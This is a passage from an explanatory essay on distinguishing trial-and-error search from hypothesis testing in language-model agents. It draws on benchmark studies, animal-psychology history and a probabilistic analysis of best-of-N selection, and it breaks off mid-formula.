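# Telling trial-and-error search from hypothesis testing in language-model agents

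## Two ways to reach the same result

A language-model agent is a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next) running in a loop of reading a situation, writing text, taking an action and observing the result. An agent may solve a problem by trial-and-error search, producing candidate answers until one works, or by hypothesis testing, forming an idea of how the problem works and checking a prediction that follows from it. Both methods can produce the same answer, so an observer needs other evidence to tell which one the agent used.

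Suppose two coding agents are each asked to fix a scheduling program that puts some meetings on the wrong day. Users in New York complain that their evening meetings show up a day late. The first agent generates 40 patches (sets of edits to the program's code), runs the program's tests on each, and submits the one that passes. The second agent reads the code and guesses that the program converts every meeting to Greenwich time before it reads off the date. If so, an early-morning meeting in Tokyo should show up a day early, which nobody has reported. The agent books a test meeting for 8 a.m. in Tokyo. The guess would be wrong if the meeting showed up on the right day, but it shows up a day early, and the agent writes a single patch.

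The two patches are identical. Each comes with a tidy log showing the file the agent opened, the line it changed and a final test run with no failures. A reviewer who has only the patches and logs cannot tell which agent used trial and error and which tested a hypothesis.

### From the bug report to the patch

A model on its own can only write text. To open a file, it writes a request, and a second piece of software, the harness, carries out the request and adds the file's contents to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that the work is finished or the harness stops it. The harness also controls how much of the earlier text the model keeps and how often it may retry. For this reason, Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and harness together. The first agent's harness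 may have started 40 separate runs, and the model that wrote the winning patch may have had no record of the other 39.

Runs on the same bug report differ because the software running the model picks each word partly at random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. After "the fault is probably in the", the word "date" might have a probability of 0.6 and "calendar" 0.2. A run that draws "calendar" then opens a different file from a run that draws "date", and the two diverge from there. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely word, and at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

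A checker then determines whether a candidate worked. For code, the checker is a test suite; for formal mathematics, it is a proof checker; elsewhere, it may be a game's win signal or a person. Proof checkers accept an argument only if every step follows, while test suites can pass incorrect code. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests to SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and found 345 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests.

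When a checker is available, developers commonly sample many attempts and keep the best. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes this as a highly effective strategy for software agents, and cites work in which a smaller model given repeated tries often solves more problems than a larger model given one. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that single attempts solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems vetted by human annotators, averaged over ten trials. The score was 82.0% when the harness ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Customers can also buy a model that works this way. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, in a setting that uses parallel computation.

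The number of discarded candidates can be large. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) allows four attempts per task, 50 steps per attempt and 16 candidates per step. One submitted patch can therefore follow up to 3,200 proposed steps, of which the agent carries out at most 200. Any of those attempts may still include a careful test of an idea, so a large number of attempts does not by itself show whether the agent was searching by trial and error or testing hypotheses.

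The observer receives only the transcript, a record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Anthropic's guide uses the word for the complete record of one attempt, including every action and intermediate result. Outsiders often get less than that, and even a complete record of the winning attempt contains nothing about the other 39.

The record of each attempt is also incomplete, because many current models write out reasoning before they answer and their makers withhold that text. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, says that the company charges for this hidden reasoning, reports its length and offers a summary, but does not release the text. In the guide's sample usage record, hidden reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produced. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic omits the thinking text by default, and a user who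 asks for it gets a summary. A model could draft and discard a dozen patches in this hidden text without the harness recording any of them.

### Equal scores, unequal work

The two agents above are invented, but researchers have recorded similar pairs. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents on the same SWE-bench bug. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, fixed it in 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered. The benchmark counts both as solved. The longer run was not necessarily blind trial and error, because an agent can learn about the bug from a failed action, but a step count can't show whether it did.

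A larger survey, *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), tried to grade the process itself. The researchers compared each of 1,136 successful runs by eight models with other successful runs on the same task, scoring whether the agent took similar steps, in a sensible order, without needless repetition. They classed 122 runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". The largest group of these, 42 runs or about 3.7% of all successes, reached a correct patch through repeated attempts with little coherence between them, which the researchers call brute-force convergence.

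The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and a model with a good pass rate could still have a high share. Opus 4.6 had the third-best pass rate of the eight models but a Lucky share of 18.7%, though it was especially prone to short runs that skipped verification, which is a different fault from brute force. These percentages are rough because the researchers set the cutoff for "lucky" themselves, and by their count 15 of the 122 runs had taken an unusual but valid route. The survey also grades one run at a time, so it doesn't cover whole attempts that a harness starts and drops.

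### Why the method matters

If a patch fixes a bug, how the agent found it doesn't matter for that bug. Similarly, a proof that a proof checker has accepted is valid however many failed attempts came before it. The method matters when someone wants to rely on the agent again.

Suppose the scheduling program also sends reminders, and the reminder code makes the same conversion in the wrong place. The second agent can apply its finding to that fault too, if the harness lets it keep its notes. The first agent has found only that 39 patches fail and one passes, which doesn't help with reminders, so it has to start trying patches again. Sahoo and colleagues worry that agents which succeed by repeated trial and error may behave unpredictably when a codebase is large, tests are expensive or actions are irreversible. They give general reasons for this but did not measure it. The problem with irreversible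 actions is clear even without a measurement, since an agent that sends payments cannot try 40 versions of a payment and keep the one that worked.

If each patch has a 1-in-40 chance of passing, trial and error will fix the next equally hard bug within 28 patches about half the time, but will need more than 118 about one time in twenty. With a 15-minute test suite, 118 patches take over 29 hours of machine time. The second agent needs one check and one test run when its guess is right, and a few more of each when it is wrong. The waste is smaller in real systems. Sahoo and colleagues counted 11.4 wasted steps per episode in Lucky Passes where agents repeated themselves blindly, compared with 2.7 in the best-graded runs. Trial and error can still be the cheaper choice. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), a system built around repeated sampling, worked through SWE-bench Verified for about $2,300, or less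 than $5 a problem.

The same system shows how much trial-and-error search depends on its checker. CodeMonkeys generated at least one correct patch for 69.8% of the problems, but it had to choose among its candidates without seeing the benchmark's own tests, and it solved only 57.4%. For the other 12.4% of the problems, it generated a correct patch but submitted a wrong one. Voting among the candidates doesn't reliably fix this, because, as *EGSS* (2026) points out, several attempts can converge on the same plausible but wrong fix. Many tasks, such as making a forecast or giving strategic advice, have no checker at all, or none that gives results in time to be useful. On those tasks, the first agent would have 40 answers and no way to choose between them. The second agent would have less evidence than it had with the bug, but it could sometimes test a prediction about the cause even when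 it couldn't test the final answer.

The difference also affects how much credit a model deserves for a result. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected that such models often generate several solutions and select the strongest. She likened this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution, which the contest does not allow. The Olympiad's president said the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the degree of human involvement. Public rankings of coding agents have a similar weakness. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) examined 147 entries and found that the design of many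 was unclear, because the benchmark's organisers did not require detailed documentation. Such a score may depend on the harness and a good test suite as well as the model, in which case a buyer with a poor test suite will not get the same results.

### The dispute over AI reasoning

The question about the two agents is part of a wider argument over whether AI reasoning is what it appears to be. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay by the science journalist John Pavlus, presents both sides. Nobody in it denies that AI models get results. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. The two sides disagree about how much the chain of thought, the text a model writes on its way to an answer, has to do with the answer.

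Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Pavlus that writing such text improves results, but that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed without harm. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. His working hypothesis is that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, and that the best systems succeed partly because ordinary software checks their output.

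Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He attributed a well-known set of negative results from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would. He cited its published chain of thought as evidence, but Pavlus notes that the text OpenAI published was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

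An observer can often tell the two coding agents apart without settling whether the process inside the model deserves to be called reasoning. The observer can check the record to see whether the second agent booked the Tokyo meeting before it wrote the patch, and can test whether a different result would have led to a different patch. The dispute does give a reason for caution about the agent's own explanation, because a model that had stumbled on the right patch could afterwards write a clear and correct paragraph about Greenwich time.

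### What an observer may have to go on

Most of the evidence that would distinguish trial-and-error search from hypothesis testing is in material that the harness discards or the model's developer withholds. Observers seldom control either decision, though some are in a better position than others.

Some observers have only the final output. The patch shows that a solution exists and, if it is readable, what kind of solution it is. An observer with the transcript can also see the order of events in the successful attempt, and would find the Tokyo meeting there unless someone had removed it. The full log, which usually only the agent's operator holds, covers every attempt the harness started, including the failures, and would immediately reveal how the first agent found its patch. Even this log omits the hidden reasoning, except for a token count and perhaps a summary. An observer who can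 rerun the agent is in the best position, because they can remove the test suite, or move the fault into the reminder code, and count how many patches the agent needs this time.

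## State what would count as hypothesis testing

An observer could describe almost any agent run as "searching" or "reasoning" without contradicting the transcript. The agent that fixed the scheduling program by generating 40 patches had to read the bug report and write plausible code each time, which many people would call reasoning. The agent that booked a test meeting in Tokyo may have searched through possible causes, such as daylight saving and date formats, before it settled on Greenwich time.

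Three narrower questions have answers that an observer can look for:

- Where does the agent try its candidates: in the world, in a simulation, or in text?
- What does a failure rule out: one candidate, or a whole class of them?
- Does the agent pick its next candidate for the chance of success, or for what the result would reveal?

Where an agent tries its candidates determines the consequences of a mistake. An agent that writes a patch can try it in the world by sending it straight to customers, in a stand-in for the world by running it against a test suite, or in text by considering and rejecting it while thinking. Both trial-and-error search and hypothesis testing can happen in any of these places, so we can't tell which method an agent used from where it tried its candidates.

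Trial-and-error search and hypothesis testing differ in what a failure rules out. When patch 17 fails its tests, the 40-patch agent can rule out only patch 17. If the Tokyo meeting had shown up on the right day, the Tokyo agent could have ruled out the Greenwich idea and every patch that moves the time conversion. Suppose exactly one of 40 possible patches works. An agent that eliminates them one at a time may need 39 failures to find it, while an agent whose tests each eliminate half of the remaining patches needs at most six tests. Real tests rarely split the possibilities so evenly, but an uneven split still saves work.

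The reason for choosing a candidate is often the easiest of the three to see. Booking a meeting in Tokyo could not have fixed the bug, so the only reason to do it was to learn from the result. But an agent can also test an idea by trying the patch it thinks most likely to work, if it would give up the idea when the patch failed. Choosing an action to gain information is therefore evidence of hypothesis testing, but not a requirement for it.

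### Cats in boxes and apes with sticks

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop, turned a button or pressed a latch. The cats clawed and bit at everything until something worked. One cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time, 30 the second, 90 the third and 7 the twenty-fourth. Thorndike argued that if an animal had worked out the mechanism, its times would drop suddenly and stay low. He took the gradual declines he saw as evidence of a habit forming, as success strengthened one movement among many. Another cat opened a difficult thumb latch in 50 seconds on its fourth trial, but later failed to open it in an hour.

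The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler (1925) objected in *The Mentality of Apes* that Thorndike's cats could often see only part of the mechanism, and so had no chance to work it out. In any test of this kind, if the experimenter hides what the subject would need to form a hypothesis, the subject will use trial and error even if it is capable of hypothesis testing.

Köhler kept everything in view in his own experiments with chimpanzees on Tenerife. In the best known, fruit lay outside the bars, beyond the reach of either of two hollow sticks. A male called Sultan failed for over an hour, and Köhler stopped the test. According to the keeper, within about five minutes Sultan was playing with the sticks, happened to hold them in line, pushed one into the other and ran to the bars to pull in a banana.

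Köhler acknowledged that chance supplied the idea, and based his argument on what Sultan did next. Sultan rejoined the sticks at once when they came apart, and added a third stick when the fruit lay farther away. Once, he was about to join two tubes when he stopped, looked at the end of the wider one, and dropped both without trying to join them. Both ends of that tube turned out to be closed. Sultan had rejected a candidate by looking at it, for a reason that would apply to any closed tube.

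A sudden success is weaker evidence than this later behaviour. Thorndike had already conceded that one lucky success could fix a very simple act as a habit. Köhler also saw repetition turn a real solution into an empty routine. After weeks of using boxes to reach hanging fruit, Sultan dragged a box to the bars when the fruit lay on the ground outside, where a box was useless. The same action can therefore come from either method at different times, and a single task can involve both. The chimpanzees seemed to grasp that a second box on top of the first would bring them closer to the fruit, but they got it to balance by fumbling that Köhler considered almost entirely unintelligent.

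Both men judged from how behaviour changed over time. Krechevsky, working with rats, and Levine, working with students, later turned this approach into experiments designed to identify the hypothesis behind a series of choices.

### Trial and error as a theory of knowledge

Trial and error became harder to distinguish from hypothesis testing when philosophers began to describe science itself as trial and error. Karl Popper (1962) argued in the essay *Science* that scientists guess a law and then try to refute it, rather than gathering observations until a law emerges. When he once told a group of physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, they asked what they were supposed to observe, because an observer needs a question first.

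Popper thought that even an amoeba proceeds by trial and error, but that science differs in its attitude to mistakes. Scientists look for their mistakes, using the most severe tests available, so that a bad theory is eliminated instead of the person who holds it. An agent would fall short of this demanding standard if it revised its ideas whenever something went wrong but never tried to make them fail.

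The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea beyond science in 1960, calling it "blind variation and selective retention". According to Stein and Lipton (1989), he used it to explain why organisms fit their surroundings, why what people see matches what is there, and why scientific theories fit the world. "Blind" means that whatever produces the candidates does not know in advance which will succeed. Later candidates need not be blind. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, describes retained knowledge as a possible "vicarious selector", which screens new trials before they are tested against the world. Sultan's rejection of the closed tube would be an example.

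Researchers argued for over half a century about whether creative thought is blind in this sense. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) says the debate stalled because neither side defined "creativity" or "blindness". He proposes describing each idea by how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it proved, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. The debate over search and reasoning in AI needs its terms defined in the same way. An agent that already knows which patch will work is neither searching nor testing when it writes that patch.

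In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged these ideas into a ladder, or "Tower of Generate-and-Test". At the bottom are Darwinian creatures, whose designs are fixed at birth and tested by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions during their lives and repeat those that work, as Thorndike's cats did. Popperian creatures first try actions in an inner model of the world, so they need not perform the options they are testing (Godfrey-Smith, 2018, *Towers and Trees*). Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, especially words.

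The ladder mainly addresses the question of where candidates are tried. It leaves the other two questions open, because a creature with an inner model could still run through its options one at a time and learn from each failure only to avoid that option. Dennett (2018) calls the scheme idealized and oversimplified.

Dennett's 1994 lecture also contains an example much like the two identical patches. A child watches a weaverbird build a nest, then builds the same nest by the same steps. The two would look the same on film, but Dennett argues that the bird probably follows narrow routines while the child knows what the whole project is for. Unexpected obstacles would reveal the difference. Beavers, for instance, seem to build in response to the sound of running water, and when a researcher played that sound through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

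### The objection that it is all search

If every rung of the ladder generates and tests, hypothesis testing may just be search over hypotheses. The agent thinks of an idea, checks it, and thinks of another if the check fails. Some programs work this way. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot to solve visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two to six pairs of before-and-after grids. AlexNot has no neural network. It runs an evolutionary search over small programs and favours those that best compress the examples. Each program is a candidate rule, a general claim that the search tests against every pair of grids. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

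The objection is correct as a point about words, but a description that fits every possible agent cannot help an observer tell two agents apart. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, acknowledges that a theory like Campbell's may be true by definition if it holds that new knowledge must "of necessity" come from blind trials.

The three questions can still tell trial-and-error search from hypothesis testing. Both scheduling agents were searching, but a single failed prediction would have let the Tokyo agent rule out a whole family of patches, while a failed patch let the 40-patch agent rule out only that patch. AlexNot falls in between. Its candidates are general rules rather than single answers, but when two rules fit equally well, it cannot ask for a new pair of grids to separate them, because the puzzle fixes the examples in advance.

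Even in trial-and-error search, a failed patch shows that every other patch with the same effect would fail too. Trial and error therefore differs from hypothesis testing in degree, and an observer can measure the difference by counting how many of those patches the agent stops trying. Suppose patch 17 moves the conversion down one line and fails, and patches 18 to 25 make the same change with different variable names. An expert could have ruled out all nine after the first failure, but the agent ruled out only one.

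### Four borderline cases

FunSearch, introduced by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, searches for mathematical constructions by evolving programs. A language model reads a few high-scoring programs and writes a new one, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and the harness stores it for later rounds if it is valid. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, groups FunSearch with systems that use a language model for approximate search and rely on an outside check to make the results reliable. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's 2025 successor, edits larger programs and can show the model the results of earlier runs.

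By the three questions, FunSearch is trial-and-error search with unusually good guesses. The evaluator tries each program by running it, a low score counts against that program alone, and the harness chooses what to build on mainly by score. The model might still form an idea of why one program beat another and use it to write the next one. But the harness doesn't save explanations with the programs, so the next call to the model starts without any account of what a failure meant. AlphaEvolve leaves more room for hypothesis testing because the model can read more about what happened, but finding out whether it does test hypotheses requires looking at particular runs as well as the design.

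Rodionov's own agent comes closer to hypothesis testing. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The agent writes a Python program that models the game, checks that the program reproduces every screen seen so far, and plans its moves inside the program before making them in the real game. A tool then carries out the plan one move at a time, compares each predicted screen with the real one, and stops at the first mismatch.

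Reproducing old screens is a weak test of the program because the agent could add a special case for each one. The harness repeatedly prompts the agent to replace these special cases with general rules. New moves are a better test because the program has to predict their results. If a prediction fails in the real game, the agent has reason to doubt a rule and every plan that relied on it, whereas a plan that fails inside the program rules out only that plan.

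The agent does less well at choosing what to try, because it generally picks moves to win rather than to find out whether its model is wrong. It fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4, but Rodionov suspects that it often settled on a wrong model early and kept refining it. That might explain why GPT-5.5 made 1,586 moves in one game without completing a level, while the weaker GPT-5.4 completed four of the six levels, although results also varied a good deal from run to run. Popper thought some stubbornness was necessary, since someone who gives up an idea too easily may never learn that it was nearly right. Rodionov proposes having the agent track competing hypotheses and prompting it for moves that could prove its model false. Rodionov has not yet published a clean comparison with simpler agents, so we can't tell from the scores how much the modelling contributed.

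Backtracking inside a single chain of reasoning can be either trial-and-error search or hypothesis testing. Suppose a model is decoding a secret message and suspects that the code shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. It could try a shift of one, write "that doesn't work", try a shift of two, and continue through all 25. Or it could notice that the message contains two different one-letter words, which in ordinary English must be "a" and "I". Those letters are eight places apart, so under any fixed shift their coded versions must also be eight places apart. If they are only three apart, all 25 shifts fail at once. Both chains of reasoning contain a guess, a failure and a change of course, so an observer can't tell them apart by counting phrases like "wait" or "that doesn't work" and has to check what the model stopped considering after the failure.

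The last case is a written hypothesis followed by a parameter sweep, in which an agent tries many values of one setting and keeps the best. For example, an agent tuning the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, might write that "a lower learning rate should help", train a model at 20 different rates, and report the winner. If the agent would have run the same 20 trials and kept the same winner without the hypothesis, the hypothesis made no difference to the search. It would have made a difference if the agent had predicted that accuracy would fall steadily as the rate rose, and had abandoned its explanation when accuracy did not. A run may also use both methods, as Köhler's chimpanzees did with their boxes. The agent might test an idea about which setting matters, then find the best value by trial and error.

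### Whose method is it?

Different parts of a system can use different methods, so a single label for "the agent" can be misleading. For example, a model may make many careful attempts while the harness simply keeps the best one.

A harness can also make an agent appear to test hypotheses. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) describes an agent for the same ARC-AGI-3 games whose harness requires a small language model to fill in a field labelled "HYPOTHESIS" and try to falsify what it wrote before planning. If the field had no hypothesis, the planning stage produced no actions. Because the harness required the hypotheses, their presence in the transcript is no evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

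The hypothesis also did not explain the agent's most consistent success, "solving" one game with its first exploratory action, before it had anything to test. Liew reports that the game software logged an error just before each of these wins, and has not confirmed how they happened. In Rodionov's test, GPT-5.5 needed 474 actions to complete all six levels of the same game, so a software fault is a likely explanation. For a related competition entry, Liew replaced the language model with breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of actions up to a certain length, and described this as equivalent to the exploration stage. Both gather information before committing to a plan, but breadth-first search involves no general hypothesis that a failure could count against, and it tries sequences in a fixed order.

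Popper anticipated part of this problem when he discussed a machine that discovers laws from repeated observations. He pointed out that its builders must first decide what the machine will treat as similar and what kinds of law it can find. Likewise, some of the credit for Rodionov's agent belongs to the harness, which supplies the checking tools, stops a plan when a prediction fails and prompts the model for simpler rules. To credit the model alone, an observer would need to know what it does without that help.

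A team of agents may use a different method from its individual members. Forty agents might each test their own hypothesis while a coordinator keeps whichever answer passes, in which case the team as a whole is using trial and error. Conversely, a team could compare hypotheses even if each member was committed to a single model. This could happen in a setup Rodionov suggests, where several agents build rival models of a game but only one of them makes moves.

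The people who run the agent may do some of the selecting, sometimes unintentionally. Some of Rodionov's runs stopped early because of service outages or usage limits. Runs in which the agent struggled usually took longer, so they were more likely to be interrupted. Restarting the interrupted runs would have replaced poor runs more often than good ones, so Rodionov reported them as they stood. A researcher who runs an agent ten times and publishes the most impressive transcript selects more directly. The published run may contain real hypothesis testing, but the researcher found it by best-of-N, which means drawing several candidates and keeping the preferred one.

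### A claim that could turn out to be false

A testable claim names the run, the part of the system it concerns, the general idea, the prediction, and what a failed prediction would have changed. For the Tokyo agent, it might read as follows:

> In this run, the model's hypothesis was that the program converts every meeting to Greenwich time before reading the date. Before writing a patch, it predicted that an 8 a.m. meeting in Tokyo would show up a day early. If the meeting had shown up on the right day, the model would have dropped every patch that moves the conversion and looked for another cause.

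Each of these sentences could be wrong. The order of events in the log could contradict the second, and a rerun in which the Tokyo meeting shows up on the right day could contradict the third.

The corresponding claim about the 40-patch agent is that its harness started 40 runs and kept the one whose patch passed, and that no failure affected what any other run tried. This claim would also be wrong if the harness gave later runs a summary of the earlier failures and those runs stopped proposing a whole family of patches as a result. In that case, the system was doing more than trial and error.

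## Work out what one success can prove

The 40-patch agent and the Tokyo agent both delivered a working patch. The more likely an agent would have been to succeed by guessing alone, the less its success supports the claim that it tested hypotheses. With enough attempts, even a poor guesser is likely to succeed.

### The selection argument

Suppose an agent makes separate attempts at a problem. Each attempt has the same probability p of success, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

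1 − (1 − p)^N

An agent with p = 0.9 succeeds 90% of the time in a single attempt, but an agent with p = 0.02 is just as likely to succeed at least once if it gets 114 attempts.

Suppose also that the checker is perfect and the observer sees only the first candidate that passes. On any attempt, the agent writes one particular correct patch with probability q. For that patch to be the first to pass on attempt 3, the first two attempts must fail and the third must produce it, which has probability (1 − p)² × q. Adding up the corresponding probabilities for attempts 1 to N gives q × [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p. Dividing by the probability that the agent succeeds at all gives q/p, which does not depend on N.

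A patch kept after 200 attempts is therefore exactly as likely to be short, elegant or well commented as one the same agent got right on its only attempt, so a reader can't work out the number of attempts from the text. If two agents have different styles, a reader who knows both might recognise which one wrote a patch, but still couldn't tell how many other patches that agent had thrown away.

### From a success to a probability

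Suppose an observer initially thinks two explanations for a success are equally likely. One is a deliberate agent that tests its ideas, makes one attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. The other is a searcher that makes up to 200 attempts, each with a probability p = 0.02 of passing, and stops when one passes, so it succeeds 98% of the time.

After a success, the probability that the agent is the deliberate one is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.98), or 38%, by Bayes' rule. The success makes the deliberate agent less likely because the searcher succeeds more often.

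Then the observer learns that the agent succeeded on its only attempt. The searcher would succeed on a single attempt 2% of the time, so the probability that the agent is deliberate becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.02), or 97%. The patch is the same in both calculations. The table shows how the result changes with the searcher's budget.

| Attempts the searcher could make | Searcher's chance of success | Probability of the deliberate agent after a success |
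|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 18% | 77% |
| 45 | 60% | 50% |
| 114 | 90% | 40% |
| 200 | 98% | 38% |

Further successes don't help if the number of attempts stays hidden. If the searcher could have made 200 attempts at each problem, it would solve five such problems in a row 92% of the time, while the deliberate agent would do so only 8% of the time. After such a streak, the probability that the agent is the deliberate one therefore falls to 8%.

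The 97% figure has two weaknesses. "One attempt" has to include any candidates the model drafted and dropped in its hidden reasoning, which the observer usually cannot count. The calculation also leaves out other explanations, such as the model remembering the answer from its training data rather than searching or testing. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, using human results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than the comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20%, which suggests they had seen those problems in training.

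### Why a convincing story does not help

A harness can select for runs in which the agent not only succeeds but also states a cause and correctly predicts a result, as the Tokyo agent did with an 8 a.m. meeting.

Suppose the scheduling fault could have any of 50 causes. In each attempt, the agent picks one at random, writes it down as a hypothesis, works out a prediction and tests it. If the prediction fails, the harness discards the attempt and starts a new one with no memory of it. Each attempt has a 1-in-50 chance of success, so p is 0.02 again, and 114 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The surviving transcript accurately records a hypothesis, a prediction that could have failed, and a confirmation, in that order. The observer doesn't see the discarded attempts, in which the agent followed the same procedure and stated wrong hypotheses just as confidently.

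A longer story is not necessarily better evidence. Once an attempt has picked the right cause, every prediction that follows from that cause will come true, so a lucky guess can lead to ten confirmed predictions as easily as one. The Tokyo meeting is good evidence of hypothesis testing if one agent booked one meeting, but poor evidence if 114 agents were testing causes at random and the observer received only the transcript of the one that was right.

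Selection can make a large difference to real work. Balunovic and colleagues gave six models the proof problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then chose one by judging them in a knockout tournament. GPT-5 did best, with 38% of the available points. A human judge who briefly reviewed some of the raw proofs found many of them very weak, and estimated that scores would probably have been below 10% without the selection. The estimate is rough, but anyone who read only the winning proofs would have overestimated the models' usual reasoning.

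### When a budget rules out blind search

A known limit on attempts can rebut the selection argument if blind guessing is unlikely enough to succeed within that limit. Suppose a task requires ten choices in a row, each among four options, and the agent finds out only at the end whether all ten were right. There are 4^10 possible sequences, so a blind attempt has a probability p of about one in a million of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most N × p. If the harness allowed at most 1,000 attempts, blind search had less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and the observer can reasonably exclude it.

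This bound fails if the agent can check each choice as it goes and undo the wrong ones. It then needs at most four tries per choice, or 40 in all. Similarly, a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit is easier to crack than one that only opens on the full code. Even an agent that has to start again after every mistake needs at most 31 runs, provided it remembers which choices failed.

Coding agents often get this kind of help. An error message may name the faulty line, and a test suite may report that 180 of 200 tests now pass. Some harnesses also choose among several candidates at every step, like the one in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*. To use the bound, an observer has to count the complete runs and also every point where the agent or its harness could drop a bad candidate.

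The bound also covers only blind search, and training makes a language model much more likely than blind search to pick the right option. If the model picks correctly 80% of the time at each of the ten choices, without testing anything, p is about 11%, and 21 attempts give it a 90% chance of success. Ruling out guessing this good requires measuring p, usually by rerunning the agent on the same problem.

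An average p from a benchmark can be badly misleading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, succeeds on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Calculating from each problem's own measured rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Repeated guessing is therefore a likely explanation for a success on one of the easier problems, but an unlikely one for a success on any of those 44.

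Combining two models may help a searcher less than expected. In the same data, Llama and Gemma-7B, a model from another company, had low success rates on mostly the same problems, and the correlation between their success rates was 0.80.

### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

Real checkers make mistakes, and an observer can sometimes use those mistakes to learn about the agent. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a harness that submits one accepted candidate at random. Let s be the probability that the checker accepts an attempt, and let a be the probability that the attempt is both accepted and correct. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

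(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It doesn't contain N, so on any one problem an accepted candidate is just as likely to be correct after 200 attempts as after one.

The fraction of accepted patches that are correct depends on p, the probability that a given patch is correct. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 5% of incorrect ones. An accepted patch from the deliberate agent, with p = 0.6, is correct 97% of the time. An accepted patch from the searcher, with p = 0.02, is correct only 29% of the time, because the searcher submits many more incorrect patches for each correct one.

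A second, stricter test therefore gives evidence about which agent produced the patch. If we start again from even odds and the searcher has 200 attempts, a patch that passes the stricter test has a 67% probability of coming from the deliberate agent, and a patch that fails has a 3% probability.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in code written by real models. They collected at least 200 solutions per model to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then ran the solutions that passed the original tests against a more thorough hidden set of tests. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. For every model, these wrong solutions were also less readable than the correct ones, on measures such as naming and commenting. Untidiness in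 code that passes its tests is therefore slight evidence that it passed by luck, at least for models and exercises like these.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that problems needing more attempts tended to be harder, and so more prone to false passes. Across a mixed set of problems, a larger budget can therefore produce a larger share of wrong answers, even though it doesn't change the share on any single problem.

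Selection leaves another kind of trace when the checker scores each candidate and the harness submits the one with the highest score. The best of 200 candidates then tends to have more of whatever the scorer rewards than the best of two, even if all of them are correct. Statisticians measure the change from a single draw to the best of N with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the outputs that best-of-N produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under best-of-N than in a single draw.

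Many papers had stated that this divergence equals

log N − (N − 1)/N

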